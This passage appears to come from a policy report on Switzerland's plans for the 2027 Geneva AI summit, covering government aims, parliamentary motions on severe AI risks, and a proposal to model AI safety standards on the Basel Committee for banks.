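The Swiss plans include parts of the Oxford proposal. Preparatory meetings will precede the summit, and the ministries say in their prospectus that working groups should produce concrete results such as declarations or agreements. But the two priorities are themes for a single summit, and the plans lack the separate core group the Oxford researchers wanted. The government mentioned neither a lasting secretariat nor a review of earlier promises in its August announcements.

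Swiss officials have modest expectations of new rules. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In September his aims put the country's appeal to AI companies ahead of international cooperation, as reported in La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026). Thomas Schneider, an experienced Swiss negotiator, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* that the organisers would concentrate on subjects that could attract the broadest consensus. That approach would favour access to AI and testing methods over limits on frontier models.

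ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on a consultation, also advises against starting a universal treaty process. It suggests a few practical results that other countries could reuse. A shared template for reporting incidents would fit this advice, and governments could adopt it without creating a new institution.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the Swiss parliament, and fourteen colleagues proposed a motion to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement about severe AI risks. The government partly shares their concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

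*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported in October that members from every party group had also called for the summit to focus on global AI risks. The government has been more receptive to an all-party motion that asks for greater ambition and the money to match. It recommends that parliament accept the motion, according to Andrey (2026), a Green politician who supports it, in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*.

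Andrey would like Geneva to do for the most critical AI systems what the Basel Committee does for large banks. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has no legal power over its members. It agrees on common standards, such as how much capital a bank should hold, and each country then writes them into its own law. An AI version could start with the safety institutes' testing methods and wouldn't need a treaty or an inspection agency. But it would need regulators who can enforce the standards at home, a power most of the institutes don't have, and it would have to include China, which isn't in the institutes' network.
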